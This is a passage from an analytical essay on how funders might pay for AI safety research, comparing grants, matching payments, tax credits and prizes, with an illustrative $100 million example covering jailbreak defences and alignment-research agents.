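A modest tax on AI chips could pay for a very large research programme, but not for the 1 percent of GDP that Jones has in mind. If, for illustration, buyers spent $400 billion a year on AI chips, a 10 percent tax would raise up to $40 billion, over 20 times the foundations' expected giving. Raising 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would take a tax of about 78 percent, even if buyers didn't cut their purchases in response.

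### Inside or outside the labs

The best argument for funding a lab is access. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs the strongest models and a lot of compute. A team inside a lab can study a model before release and change how the lab trains the next one. An outside team may find a fault months later than an inside team would, and then has to persuade the lab to fix it.

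However, labs aren't the only organizations with access to leading models. AISI has priority access, along with more than 100 technical staff. Theoretical research may not need such access. Resolution admits that AI developers have more resources and get faster feedback on their ideas, but it thinks current AI systems can make real progress on alignment theory. It hopes to work as fast as a lab. It pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities, though it won't match the shares that labs give their staff.

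OpenAI argues for outside research on other grounds. It thinks labs have no advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Independent work matters most if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems, since labs have probably bet on the same methods. OpenAI funds outside researchers, so it benefits from this argument, but Bengio, a critic of the labs, reaches a similar conclusion.

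Outside funding also displaces less of a lab's spending. In the earlier illustrations, a grant for work the lab was already doing added 10 cents of safety research per dollar, while outside research that replaced half as much of the lab's work added 55 cents. The lab's researchers would have to be 5.5 times as productive per dollar to make up the difference. They might be for an experiment on an unreleased model, which outsiders can't do, but this seems unlikely for most published research. A grant for work entirely new to the lab avoids this displacement.

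Independence is a matter of degree. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all support the Alignment Project. OpenAI says its grant does not influence which projects AISI selects, but lets AISI fund more of the proposals experts have already reviewed. Even so, researchers who hope for another grant might hesitate to criticise a backer.

The same concern applies to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand risks from AI. It plans to invest over $1 billion across its programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and life sciences in the longer term. Only part of this will go to the safety of AI models, because the resilience programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity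 and young people. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so an evaluation that hurt OpenAI's sales would also reduce the money available for grants. Resolution expects a further wave of donations after Anthropic lists its shares, which would create a similar link. Funders without such holdings could therefore do the most good by paying for the research that a lab's shareholders least want.

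A funder can pay outsiders to develop a safety method and then pay labs to use it. Adoption can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic's jailbreak defence. A lab might not be willing to pay that much for the public's benefit, and research that no lab uses reduces very little risk.

### Which design suits which work

The table compares the designs from the funder's point of view. "Cheaper" means the payment lowers what the lab itself pays for one more dollar of safety research.

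| Design | What triggers payment | The lab's next dollar of safety | Main way it buys capability | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to outsiders | An accepted proposal | No cheaper | The lab cuts similar work | Topics that labs neglect |
| Grant to a lab's team | An agreed budget | No cheaper, unless the work is new to the lab | The grant frees the lab's own money | Research on unreleased models |
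| Match above a baseline | Added spending | Cheaper | The lab expands the work that helps its products | Named work with a known baseline |
| Donated compute or access | An accepted proposal | No cheaper | Experiments improve training methods | Outside tests of strong models |
| Tax credit | A tax return | Cheaper | The lab relabels capability work | Many companies, clear definitions |
| Prize or advance purchase | A result | Worth more if the lab might win | The target rises with capability | Goals that a judge can check |
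| Pooled industry fund | An accepted proposal | Cheaper only if members' payments depend on each other | Members favour research useful to their products | Shared tests and tools |
| Payment after a danger threshold | Work moved from risky research | Cheaper once the lab qualifies | A lab crosses the threshold to qualify | Sudden, rapid automation |

A funder can combine designs. For example, it could match a lab's added spending but withhold a fifth of the match until outside experts confirm the results.

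### An example with $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million for one year and is considering two kinds of safety work at one lab: defending against jailbreaks and developing AI agents that do alignment research. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Without the funder's money, the lab would spend $150 million each on the defences and the agent research, and both the funder and the lab know this. An added dollar for either prevents $3 of expected harm. But both also advance capability, and a dollar of capability research does $2 of harm. A dollar of defences advances capability a tenth as much, so it does $0.20 of harm and is worth $2.80 to outsiders. A dollar of agent research advances capability nine tenths as much, so it does $1.80 of harm and is worth $1.20.

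The lab will do more work on defences if the funder pays 80 cents of each added dollar. It needs only 40 cents for agent research, because the agents also help its business. If the funding frees some of the lab's own money, the lab puts 45 percent of that into capability research, 10 percent into safety (split evenly between defences and agent research) and the rest into other things. Each freed dollar therefore leaves outsiders 70 cents worse off.

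| How the funder spends $100m | Added safety research | Net benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to the lab for any safety work | $10m | −$70m |
| 80 cents per added dollar of any safety work | $130m | $115m |
| 40 cents per added dollar of agent research | $250m | $300m |
| 80 cents per added dollar of defences | $125m | $350m |
| Outside grants for defences that replace half as much of the lab's work | $55m | $105m |
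| Outside grants for defences the lab doesn't work on | $100m | $280m |

The plain grant does damage even though the lab spends all of it on safety research. Paying one rate for any added safety work is better, but the lab then chooses agent research, which it would have done for half as much, and keeps the difference. Specifying which work to fund and setting a separate rate for it roughly triples the benefit.

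Agent research comes close to defences in value despite its spillover, because the lab will do it so cheaply. It is the better purchase if each dollar of capability research does less than about $1.76 of harm. At $1 of harm per dollar, spending $100 million on agent research brings a net benefit of $525 million, compared with about $363 million for defences. At $3, it brings $75 million, compared with about $338 million for defences.

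The lab probably can't expand its work on defences by $125 million in a year, because it has to find the researchers. If it can expand by $75 million, the funder pays $60 million and outsiders gain $210 million. The remaining $40 million would bring outsiders another $120 million if the funder spent it on agent research at the lab, or $112 million if it went to outside grants for defences the lab doesn't work on, such as safeguards for models that anyone can download.

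The outside grants are the better choice even though their calculated benefit is slightly lower. If just over 5 percent of the supposedly added agent research would have happened anyway, the grants have the larger benefit. That is quite likely, since labs are quickly expanding their use of research agents and a baseline agreed in January could be too low by June. The benefit of the grants also hardly changes with the harm from capability research, whereas the benefit of agent research falls from $210 million to $30 million as that harm rises from $1 to $3 per dollar.

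The funder would therefore offer the lab up to $60 million for defences and give $40 million to outside researchers. It would pay the lab each quarter, after an auditor had compared the lab's spending on defences with the baseline and checked that it hadn't cut other safety work to fund them.
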